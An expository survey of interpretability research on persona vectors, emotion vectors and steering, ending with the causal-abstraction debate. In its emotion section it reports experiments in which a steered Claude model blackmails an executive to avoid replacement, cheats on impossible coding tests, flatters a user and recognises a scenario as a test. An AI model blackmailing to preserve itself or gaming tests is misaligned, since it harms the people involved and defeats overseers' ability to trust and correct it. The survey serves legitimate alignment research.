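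These results concern evaluation awareness and, in a smaller test, refusal. Persona-vector studies usually combine several phrasings, which should make their vectors depend less on any one of them. Anyone who wants to rank models by sycophancy should still build the vector from many different phrasings. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of evaluation awareness would need at least about nine phrasings, and more test questions would hardly help.

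### Predictions under new prompts

Anthropic tested persona vectors on system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. These prompts ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The evil vector tended to be active before the model began writing an evil answer, so it predicted the model's behaviour on data that had not been used to build the vector.

But the new prompts contained instructions like those researchers had contrasted to build the evil vector. An instruction to be cruel may both activate the vector and lead to a cruel answer, so the vector might reflect the instruction without reflecting anything that produces the cruelty. To check, one could give a model the same prompt many times and see whether the vector is more active before cruel answers than before kind ones. Shuffling the "cruel" and "kind" labels among answers to the same prompt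 would give a suitable control.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) has the same difficulty, although its researchers had Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, write the test prompts. Haiku wrote 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of intensity. The requested level accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the vector's scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It accounted for 56 or 57 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34 per cent for hallucination. These figures measure how closely the scores follow the level requested in the prompt, whether or not the model then behaves that way.

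Hallucination may be harder to capture than humor because people rarely ask for it. They can request more jokes in many natural ways, but a model that makes up a date usually does so without being told to. A vector built from requested hallucinations might miss the unrequested ones, which are those that matter to users.

### Forecasts from training data

Anthropic's fine-tuning tests are further removed from the original instructions. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples, and it can unintentionally change a model's character. One dataset consisted of wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Models trained on it became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more, even on questions unrelated to mathematics.

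To forecast such changes, the researchers compare the answers in a dataset with the answers the model would have given to the same questions. The projection difference is the difference between their average scores along a trait vector. If the dataset's answers averaged 7 on the two-unit scale and the model's own averaged 4, the projection difference would be 3. According to Anthropic, this number, which can be calculated before training, predicted well which of its datasets would produce which traits.

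Anthropic had designed those datasets to change the models' character, so large differences between them were expected. For a harder test, the researchers used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They trained separate models on the conversations with the highest projection difference for a trait, on those with the lowest, and on a random selection. The models trained on the highest-difference conversations showed more of the trait than those trained on the random selection, and the models trained on the lowest-difference conversations usually showed less.

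This pattern remained after a judge model removed the conversations that openly showed the trait, so the vector detected something in the training data that the judge had missed. For example, requests for romantic role-play strongly activated the sycophancy vector, although few people would call such conversations flattery.

The researchers also used the vectors to change what the models learned. Subtracting a vector from a model's activations after training on bad examples reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better, because the models picked up less of the trait and lost little or none of their general ability. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Since the added vector already pushes the activations toward the trait, training on the bad examples changes the weights less in that direction. When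 the researchers then stop adding the vector, the model behaves much as it did before training.

A vector that captured only the wording of the original instructions would be unlikely to predict the effect of ordinary conversations or to limit what a model learns from incorrect arithmetic. These results therefore support the claim that the vectors correspond to something that training changes. They don't show that each trait has only one such vector, or that the vector captures the whole trait.

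### How much depends on the judge

Tests of trait vectors differ in what makes them independent of how the vectors were built. *PERSONA* (2026), for example, replaces the judge with a standard personality questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Adding more of the "outgoing" vector raised a model's extraversion score almost in proportion, and most other vectors had similar effects on the matching scores. "Dependable" was an exception, possibly because the model's conscientiousness score was already high.

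| Result | Separate from the data that built the vector? | What measured the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before an answer (Anthropic) | New prompts, but similar instructions | A judge model |
| Forecasts from real conversations (Anthropic) | Yes | A judge model |
| Steering on separate questions (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Yes | The judge that had filtered the answers |
| Graded system prompts (*Neural Transparency*) | New prompts, but similar instructions | The level requested in the prompt |
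| Steered questionnaires (*PERSONA*) | Yes | The model's description of itself |

Using a questionnaire removes the need for a judge, but Han and colleagues found that models' answers to questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly. A vector that makes a model use outgoing words would also probably make it agree that it is outgoing.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge matters by repeating their work with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-4.1-mini. For all four traits, the vectors obtained with the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. The judge's scores also agreed closely with human ratings. One judge's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the results. But both judges used the same descriptions, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in those descriptions.

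One could also choose a behaviour that can be scored without a judge. If a sycophancy vector makes a model abandon correct arithmetic answers when a user objects, anyone can check the answers with a calculator and count how often that happens.

### One trait under several personas

Researchers can get different vectors for the same trait depending on the kind of text they use. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three vectors for evil in the open model OLMo-3-7B, one from descriptions of an evil character, one from dialogues and one from stories. The cosine between any two was below 0.5. The vectors were far more similar than chance would produce, since two random directions in 4,000 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05, but they still pointed in clearly different directions.

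All three vectors nevertheless made the model more evil, including in kinds of text not used to build them. Without steering, the model scored between 1 and 2 out of 100. The vector from stories raised its score by about 26 points in dialogues and 6 in stories. The vector from dialogues raised it by 19 points in dialogues and 4 in stories, though the 4-point increase may have been chance. So a vector that steers a trait in a given kind of text may not be the only one that does, or the most effective.

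Chat models usually speak as the Assistant, the helpful character their developers trained them to play, and researchers usually build trait vectors while the model is in this role. Users can also ask the model to play other characters, such as a pirate or a villain. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports rebuilding the vectors under such personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and so did the effects of steering and the accuracy of probes. If this holds generally, a monitor built for the Assistant could work worst when the model leaves that role, which is when its developers would most want a warning.

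A vector for preferences transferred better. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers found the vector using the Assistant alone, then used it to steer a model's choice between two tasks under six personas. On average, the model chose the steered task about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted the vector and about 95 per cent when they added it. In open-ended conversations, the same vector seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

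The two findings are compatible. A vector found in the Assistant may still work under another persona, even if researchers would have found a different vector there, just as the three evil vectors worked on one another's texts. But its name may no longer describe what it does. Someone who knew the preference vector only from the villain might well have called it an evil vector. It may help to check first how far a model is from its usual role. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that measures this distance in several models, and finds that movement along it predicts when a model will slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour.

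### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the persona-vector method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits included empathy with patients, patience with pupils and resourcefulness in tasks. They sorted the traits by how strongly a model showed each one without steering and how much the trait's score rose under the strongest steering.

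| Label | Score without steering | Rise under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 out of 100 | At most 10 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 |
| Intractable | Below 70, or no usable examples | At most 10, where measurable |

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks were natural in both models. In Qwen3-8B, the most steerable traits were exaggeration, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and emotional over-involvement with patients. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out departures from a model's defaults. The scale partly explains this result, because a trait that already scores 95 can rise by only 5 points, however well its vector works.

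They also suggest a way to assign the labels with less computation, relying mainly on the score without steering. Its labels matched those from the full procedure for 92.5 per cent of the traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. But the same score, with the same cut-off of 70, partly defines the labels in the full procedure, so high agreement was likely.

For one group of traits, the audit includes a check by a psychologist who had no part in the scoring and had not seen the results. The psychologist judged which of 17 ways of treating patients were desirable and chose seven. Six of the seven were natural in both models, and none of the other ten was. Natural traits are those the models already showed without the vectors, so this is good evidence that the models' default behaviour matches what one expert would want, but hardly evidence about the vectors.

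gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, which left D⁺ empty, so Zeng and colleagues built its evil vector from a version of the model that had been retrained to refuse less. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to about 62 at the best setting. Because the examples came from the retrained model, the result can't come from the original repeating its own answers. But gpt-oss-20b also scored the answers, including its own. The researchers had compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model and found similar patterns, which makes a gross error unlikely but doesn't rule out a bias towards its own answers.

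Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same length or with vectors built from shuffled labels. These comparisons matter most for traits such as hallucination and exaggeration, since almost any large disturbance might make a model get facts wrong or write wildly. If random vectors raised the hallucination score by nearly as much as the hallucination vector, most of that vector's effect would have come from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

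## What changing an emotion vector shows about its role

If researchers steer a model with a hallucination vector and the model makes up more facts, the vector has changed the same behaviour they used to find it. They would learn more if a vector also changed behaviour outside its definition, such as whether the model cheats at programming. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports several such effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model. The effects came from emotion vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to concepts such as desperation or calm.

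### From stories to vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words. For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They told the model not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, so it had to convey the emotion through a character's actions, speech, thoughts and bodily sensations.

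The same model then read the stories, and the researchers averaged its activation vectors over each one. They left out the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words), where the emotion might not yet be clear. If m(e) is the mean for stories about emotion e, and m is the mean across all the emotions, the emotion vector is

v(e) = m(e) − m.

A persona vector contrasts a trait with its opposite, whereas an emotion vector contrasts one emotion with the average of all 171. The researchers also had the model write emotionless dialogues and found the main directions along which its activations varied on that text. They removed those directions from the emotion vectors, although their main findings were much the same without this step.

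Because the model wrote its own example stories, the vectors capture the model's associations with each emotion, which may differ from people's. The researchers read sample stories for thirty of the emotions and judged that they conveyed the intended emotions.

### Whether the vectors respond to more than words

In a large collection of other documents and conversations, the passages that most strongly activated a vector generally illustrated its emotion. This check covers only the strongest responses, so a vector could pass it and still respond weakly to a lot of unrelated text.

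Next, the researchers wrote 12 user messages that each suggested an emotion without naming it. In one, a user who had been out of work for 18 months had just received an eviction notice. The researchers measured how strongly each vector activated at the last token before the model's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally activated strongly. The "loving" vector activated on all 12 messages, which fits the model's tendency to answer such messages with sympathy.

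But a message about eviction and lost savings contains many words that often occur near "desperate". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much these associations explain on their own, using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear around it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order, so no network processed the story. The stories came from a replication in which a different model followed the same instructions for 12 emotions.

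The averaged word vectors gave the right emotion for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories on topics that Barenholtz had not used to build the directions. Random guessing would be right for about 8 per cent. Even directions built from the 12 emotion names alone gave the right emotion for 28 to 33 per cent. So a vector that sorts stories by emotion may reflect little more than vocabulary, even if the stories never name the emotion.

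Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, which are also the main dimensions in human ratings. The researchers treated this match only as a sanity check, because simple word vectors might well show the same arrangement.

One pair of messages provided a better test of whether the vectors respond to meaning. In both, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The only difference is one digit in the dose, which is a safe 1,000 mg in one message and a potentially fatal 8,000 mg in the other. In the early layers, the vectors showed no systematic difference between the messages, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the higher dose.

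Word associations can hardly explain this response to the higher dose, because the model must combine the number with the drug and the request to produce it. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot test this. The vector responded to the danger rather than the user's mood, since the user is cheerful in both messages.

### What steering adds to correlation

An emotion vector could be like the barometer that predicts a storm without producing it, responding to the same situations that change a model's behaviour while having no effect of its own. Steering is a way of pushing the needle to see whether it rains. Researchers replace a layer's activation vector h with

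h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. Sofroniew and colleagues state strengths relative to the average length of the layer's activation vectors, so at a strength of 0.05 they add a vector one-twentieth as long as a typical activation vector.

They first used this to study preferences. They listed 64 activities, ranging from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between each pair, in both orders. They then used the 4,032 choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

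The "blissful" vector was more active when the model read about activities it preferred (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector was less active (r = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model on half of the activities, adding a vector only while it processed the words that described them. "Blissful" raised the activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, a gain of 212 points raises an even chance of being chosen to about 77 per cent. Across the 35 vectors they tried, each vector's steering effect closely tracked its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

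The activity of the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors correlated with preference about equally well in most layers, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Those layers could not have been identified from the correlations alone.

The preference test has two weaknesses. It steered the model at a strength of 0.5, at which the model may have mistaken the listed activities for different ones. When the researchers asked it to describe defrauding elderly people and steered it with "blissful" at 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Also, the pleasantness of an emotion largely predicted how its vector correlated with preference (r = 0.76), so a general measure of good and bad could explain most of the result without bliss in particular contributing.

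### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The later experiments used much weaker steering. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant and learns from e-mails that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version so often recognised the scenario as a test that it didn't blackmail anyone.

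In another, the model has to write code for tests it can pass only by cheating. One task is to add up a list of numbers faster than is possible for an arbitrary list. The numbers in the test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive and how often it cheated on this task, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

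| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven impossible tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as the researchers went from steering strongly away from "desperate" to steering strongly towards it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent over the same range.

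Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness cannot explain these results. The size of the disturbance alone cannot explain them either, because adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would still be useful.

Steering sometimes reduced blackmail without improving the model's behaviour. Steering slightly towards "angry" increased blackmail, but steering further reduced it, partly because the model angrily told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten the executive with. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. Steering away from "nervous" produced more blackmail and fewer moral reservations about it.

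The model also became more sycophantic when the researchers steered it towards "happy", "loving" or "calm". For example, when a user believed that his paintings foretold disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. It encouraged him to think he had a gift when steered towards "loving". Steering away from these emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

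Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that emotion vectors fully explain any of this behaviour, which probably depends on many other representations too. They also expect the vectors to contain some irrelevant features of the stories.

### Many vectors with the same effect

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that changing a model's behaviour by steering with a vector does not show that the vector is the pattern the model normally uses, because many other vectors would have had the same effect.

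A layer of two units shows why. Suppose a threatening situation produces the activations (3, 1), and the "desperate" vector is also (3, 1). Later in the network, a unit adds the two values to get a score for writing a threat. Steering with (3, 1) raises this score by 4, and so does steering with (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4), because each differs from (3, 1) by a multiple of (1, −1), which leaves the sum unchanged. Measuring the effect on the score therefore can't distinguish these vectors, even though (4, 0) and (0, 4) are at right angles to each other.

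In general, the effect of weak steering on a model's output o is approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output changes when each activation rises slightly. In the example, J is (1, 1) and Jv is 3 + 1 = 4. If Jw = 0 for some vector w, as it does for (1, −1), then adding any multiple of w to v doesn't change v's effect on the output. Such vectors w make up the null space of J.

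Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is smooth enough for the approximation to hold, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations, and that at least some changes to the layer affect the output. They conclude that for any steering vector there are infinitely many others, pointing in different directions, that have the same effect within the approximation.

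These assumptions are not quite enough for the conclusion, because the proof requires a direction that doesn't affect the output and they guarantee only that some direction does. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the paper, has 4,096 units, and the model outputs a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. With so many outputs, J need not have a null space, although Venkatesh and Kurapath cite earlier work suggesting that many directions have little effect in practice.

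J can also change with the prompt, but their definition requires equivalent vectors to have the same effect on every prompt. If another prompt led the later layers to subtract the second unit from the first, (4, 0) would raise the result by 4 and (0, 4) would lower it by 4.

Researchers built vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They then added a random vector at right angles to each one and compared the steered outputs with those from the original vector alone. The average difference for each trait was below 0.2 standard deviations. Adding a random vector should change little, because a random direction among thousands seldom has much effect. The result therefore does not show that the random vector could have replaced the original.

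A second comparison tests more directly whether one vector can replace another. Venkatesh and Kurapath built another vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. The two vectors for a trait often pointed in very different directions, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that both do almost nothing would also have similar effects, so this comparison means little without the unsteered model's scores. In a further test, adding a random vector made a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy measurement, but a real difference between the vectors could produce the same result.

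Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering works, but deny that its success identifies one direction as the model's representation of a trait. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three vectors for evil pointed in clearly different directions, yet each made the model more evil.

One way to narrow the choice is to remove a direction instead of adding to it, by subtracting the part of the current activations that lies along it. In the two-unit example, the threatening situation produces activations of (3, 1) and a threat score of 4.

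| Vector | Rise in threat score when added | Threat score left after removing its direction |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 3 |

Removal rules out (4, 0) and (0, 4) as the whole source of the threat, but not (2, 2). A researcher can rule out (2, 2) by reading the layer, which shows that the situation produces (3, 1). Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition of equivalence compares only outputs, although anyone who can steer a layer can usually also read it.

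Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario, ran each fifty times, and measured activity in the layer. The "desperate" vector was generally more active on the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model had begun to reply. Six versions is a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways. But steering with the vector also increased blackmail, and that agreement would be a coincidence if the vector were unrelated to what the model normally uses.

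### Desperate stories and desperate acts

Someone could still object that the choice of vector guaranteed the result. The researchers chose the "desperate" vector because it responds to stories about desperate people. Adding it gives the model more of whatever those stories have in common, so it is unsurprising that the model then writes like a desperate person.

The objection is right about one experiment, in which the researchers had the model complete a sentence beginning "He feels". Steering with an emotion vector made the matching emotion word more likely, which confirms little more than that the researchers had built the vector correctly.

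The objection that steering only changes the tone of the text applies less well to the preference test, where the model just chose between two letters, and to the programming tasks. The model steered towards "desperate" cheated on the list task without any visible sign of emotion in its reasoning, so the vector did more than make the text sound desperate. The vector also did not insert the events of the stories used to derive it. When asked what had just happened, the steered model replied that the conversation had only just begun.

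However, the stories describe what desperate people do as well as how they feel. In one published example, a man keeps approaching a woman even though a lawyer has warned him that he will be arrested. In another, a researcher who is about to lose his project spends the night sending copies of it to his personal email. A vector built from such stories may partly represent a willingness to break rules, which could produce the cheating by itself.

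Two new sets of stories would help separate these explanations, one about desperate people who stay honest and one about calm people who cheat. If a vector from the first set still made the model cheat, rule-breaking in the original stories could not be the whole explanation. If only a vector from the second set did, "desperate" would be a misleading name for what the original vector contributed.

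### Other tasks and other models

The objection is also weaker when an intervention affects tasks unlike the texts used to derive it. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for such effects with the five personality traits. They used a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and a second network that breaks its activations down into features, as Bricken and colleagues had done.

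For each trait, they collected 500 pairs of reactions, one high and one low in the trait. Both reactions in a pair were to the same situation, so differences between situations could not influence the choice of features. They kept features that responded to many more reactions of one kind than of the other, then steered the model with each feature and looked for a clear change in its answers. This last requirement was lenient, since a change on one question was enough.

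They also reworded all the reactions to see whether the features depended on particular words. The agreeableness feature had responded to 202 of the agreeable reactions and 45 of the disagreeable ones, and after rewording the numbers were 224 and 64. But the neuroticism feature's numbers went from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101, which nearly halved the gap, so its response depended partly on wording.

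Steering with the chosen features then shifted the model's advice in either direction in a separate set of situations, while its answers remained coherent. On a test of social abilities, each intervention had benefits and drawbacks, which Zhang and colleagues report resembled what psychologists have found in people with the same traits. Circular analysis is unlikely to explain these results, because the tasks were new. The resemblance to people is weaker evidence, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about what agreeable or anxious people are like. A better test would use findings that contradict popular belief about a trait, which the model is less likely to have learned from ordinary text.

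Some evidence also comes from a study of 25 open models from five families. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026), whose work Barenholtz re-examined, built a direction for pain in each model. Steering with these directions made models express worthlessness and, in some cases, choose actions that deleted a user's photos. Because different models have different units, they had to build a new direction for each one, and only the method carried over from one model to another.

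Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors can also often distinguish sentences about pain from control sentences. Given one of each, the vectors ranked the pain sentence higher 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the language models. However, the word vectors do not explain the effects of steering.

The pain direction also looked more or less specific depending on what Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted. Its cosine with the fear direction was only 0.12 when they subtracted a mixture of controls that included fearful sentences, but 0.58 when they used neutral sentences as the baseline for both directions. Emotion vectors have a similar limitation, because subtracting the average of all 171 emotions removes whatever those emotions share. One would want to rebuild the desperation vector with a neutral baseline and compare it with vectors for other kinds of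 distress before concluding that desperation in particular causes cheating.

### Representing an emotion and having one

A novelist must represent fear to write a frightened character, but doesn't have to be afraid. Language models learn to predict text by people in every kind of mood, so representing emotions would help them predict it, whether or not they have any. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the best current evidence is for emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

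The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues partly fit the comparison with a novelist. They respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as to those the Assistant expresses. The researchers found separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the other party's, and the two kinds were nearly at right angles. Steering with the speaker's "afraid" vector made the model plead for help in reply to a simple greeting, while steering with the other party's "afraid" vector made it offer reassurance. But the vectors were much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model distinguished the speaker from the listener, but the researchers found no emotion vectors reserved for the Assistant.

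The comparison is less apt for actions. A novelist who makes a character commit blackmail has not blackmailed anyone, but a language model acts by writing what the Assistant does next. If its text sends e-mails or runs code, the Assistant's desperation has real consequences. For this reason, Sofroniew and colleagues reject the suggestion that the vectors are "just" part of simulating a character. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that are caused by representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

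On the functionalist view described earlier, a state is fear if it has the right causes and effects. The Tylenol messages give evidence about the causes, and the steering experiments give evidence about the effects. It remains doubtful whether the state belongs to the Assistant the way a person's fear belongs to her. One could test this by having the Assistant write a story about a desperate character while it works on an impossible programming task. If the character's desperation made the Assistant cheat just as much as its own predicament does, the vector would be a general influence on the text rather than an emotion specific to the Assistant.

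Human emotions also tend to last, so someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The emotion vectors mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words, so the researchers looked for a longer-lasting record. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, using dialogues in which the character expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with no clear emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

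A model may not need such a record, because its attention components can retrieve information from earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant. In one pair of messages, a user describes a marriage as going either well or badly, then announces an anniversary party in identical words. Activations in the later layers still differed between the two versions while the model read about the party, and activation of the "happy" vector differed strongly just before the reply. A man with severe amnesia might be similar if he kept a note saying that his friend had died and grieved each time he read it. We could question whether he is sad between readings, but his grief is real enough to affect what he does.

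To find out how much the effect of bad news depends on the model's attention to it later, researchers could give a model bad news, then a long neutral task, then a choice that the news should influence. If they blocked attention to the news during the task and the choice, and the news still affected the choice, something other than direct attention must have carried its effect forward.

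## When a mapping from network to psychology can fit anything

Researchers who call a direction in activation space "desperation" are matching something in a network with something in psychology. If they can match the two however they like, a good match provides no evidence. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, if the mapping is unrestricted enough, almost any physical object carries out any computation. Their argument about computer programs applies equally well to beliefs and moods.

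### Rocks that compute

Suppose a rock is warming in the sun. Its temperature is 10.1 degrees at noon and rises by a tenth of a degree every minute. Someone claims that the rock runs a traffic light's program, because he lets 10.1 and 10.3 stand for red and 10.2 and 10.4 for green. Under this mapping, the rock goes through red, green, red and green in the right order. As long as the rock never repeats a state, a longer mapping can match its states to any sequence, such as the steps of a word processor or a person's shift from hope to doubt to despair.

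David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. If a pedestrian had pressed the button at a real traffic light, the light would have changed early. The mapping for the rock has no entry for a button press, so it fails this requirement. Chalmers also required that separate parts of the object correspond to separate parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way.

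These conditions are hard to check in a brain, but in a neural network researchers can set any unit to any value and observe the effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes what researchers should look for, using causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one.

### Swapping states between runs

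The simple model, or high-level model, lists the steps the network is supposed to follow. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for a pair of circles and a pair of stars, because both pairs match. The answer is also yes for a circle with a star and a square with a cross, because neither pair matches. The high-level model has two inner variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. It outputs yes if the two variables have the same value.

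A simplified version of the example network does the task with the symbols 0 and 1. Unit 1 computes the first symbol minus the second, unit 2 computes the second minus the first, and a ReLU turns negative results into zero. The sum of units 1 and 2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair. Later units calculate the distance between the two sums, so the output is 0 (yes) if both pairs match or neither does, and 1 (no) if only one matches.

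An alignment map specifies which part of the network's state corresponds to each variable. Here it assigns units 1 and 2 to the first pair, and units 3 and 4 to the second. An interchange intervention tests the map by copying one of these parts from one run (the source) into another (the base).

| Run | Symbols | Units 1 to 4 | First pair | Second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 1 and 0 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Same | Different | 1 (no) |
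| Source | 1 0 and 0 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Different | Same | 1 (no) |
| Base with units 1 and 2 from the source | | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Different | Different | 0 (yes) |

The high-level model also changes its answer to yes if one sets the first variable in its base run to "different", since neither pair then matches. Both original runs ended in no, so the swap can't have copied the yes from either of them.

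Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the high-level model agree:

accuracy = (swaps after which the two give the same answer) / (all swaps tried).

This map is 100 per cent accurate. A map that assigned the first pair to unit 1 alone would be about 66 per cent accurate over all possible pairs of runs, counting any output above zero as a no. Unit 1 stays at 0 when the first pair is 0 1, so copying its value into the base run would not carry over the information that the pair differs.

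Training seldom produces a network as tidy as this one. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task, no group of units corresponded to either variable, but rotating the activation space was enough to reveal both. A rotation is one kind of alignment map φ, which turns a layer's activation vector into a new list of numbers. Researchers copy some of those numbers from the source to the base, then run φ backwards to get an activation vector, and the network continues from there. For example, in the four-unit layer for praise and French, copying the praise from the glowing review into the French railway timetable gives three degrees of praise and two of French. The layer then holds (5, 1, 5, 1), and every unit has changed.

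Researchers don't know the right rotation in advance, so they train the map. They perform many swaps, compare the network's answers with the high-level model's, and adjust the map to reduce the disagreement. They then measure the map's accuracy on new swaps.

The same method could test a psychological claim. Suppose testers think a model praises a poem if it judges the poem good or registers that the user wrote it. They could copy the state for "the user wrote it" into a run where a stranger wrote a bad poem, and see whether the model now praises that poem.

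### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Chalmers's conditions seem to exclude the rock, and interchange interventions turn them into a test that a network can fail. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, a network always passes if the analyst may use any invertible map, because for every algorithm that solves the network's task, some such map matches the two perfectly.

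| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one by one | Inputs that vary continuously, unlike texts or digital images |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Networks in which a ReLU or a narrow layer merges inputs |
| At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer | Language models that can never produce certain words |
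| The network has room for the algorithm's variables, with a unit to spare in each layer | Very small networks or very long algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Untrained networks |

In the proof, the map gives every activation vector that occurs in practice its own code number and puts such a code in every place on the new list. This is possible because a single real number can have infinitely many decimal places and so can carry any amount of information. Each number on the list then identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of whichever variable the analyst assigns to it.

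After a swap, the list has some codes from the source and some from the base, a combination that no ordinary run would produce. Nothing yet determines which activation vector this combination should become when the map runs backwards, so the proof can assign it one that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm would give for those codes. Infinitely many vectors do this, so each combination can have a different one, which keeps the map reversible.

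In the pair-matching network, the later units compare the two pairs. With the map from the proof, the comparison happens in the map instead, and the later units only turn a chosen activation vector into a yes or a no. The map is like an invigilator who works out the answers to a student's exam and guides his hand to the right boxes, so the student needs to be able to tick any box but needn't know the subject.

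As Geiger and colleagues point out, the theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments because the match holds for what would have happened as well as for what did. It also means that the test cannot be used to choose between two accounts of a network's reasons. If two high-level models always give the same answers but attribute different intermediate beliefs to the network, a sufficiently unrestricted mapping will fit both perfectly.

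### Perfect scores from random weights

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on a small network that does the pair-matching task. The first kind selected single units, the second rotated the activation space, and the third was a non-linear neural network. For the high-level model with two variables, accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the last of three layers, while accuracy with non-linear maps was close to perfect in all three. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

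In the second task, a language model must complete a text that introduces two people, such as Anna and Ben, and breaks off after "Ben gave it to". The correct continuation is "Anna". The high-level model has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy for all four models when the models' weights were random. In the largest model, which began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, and even before training began.

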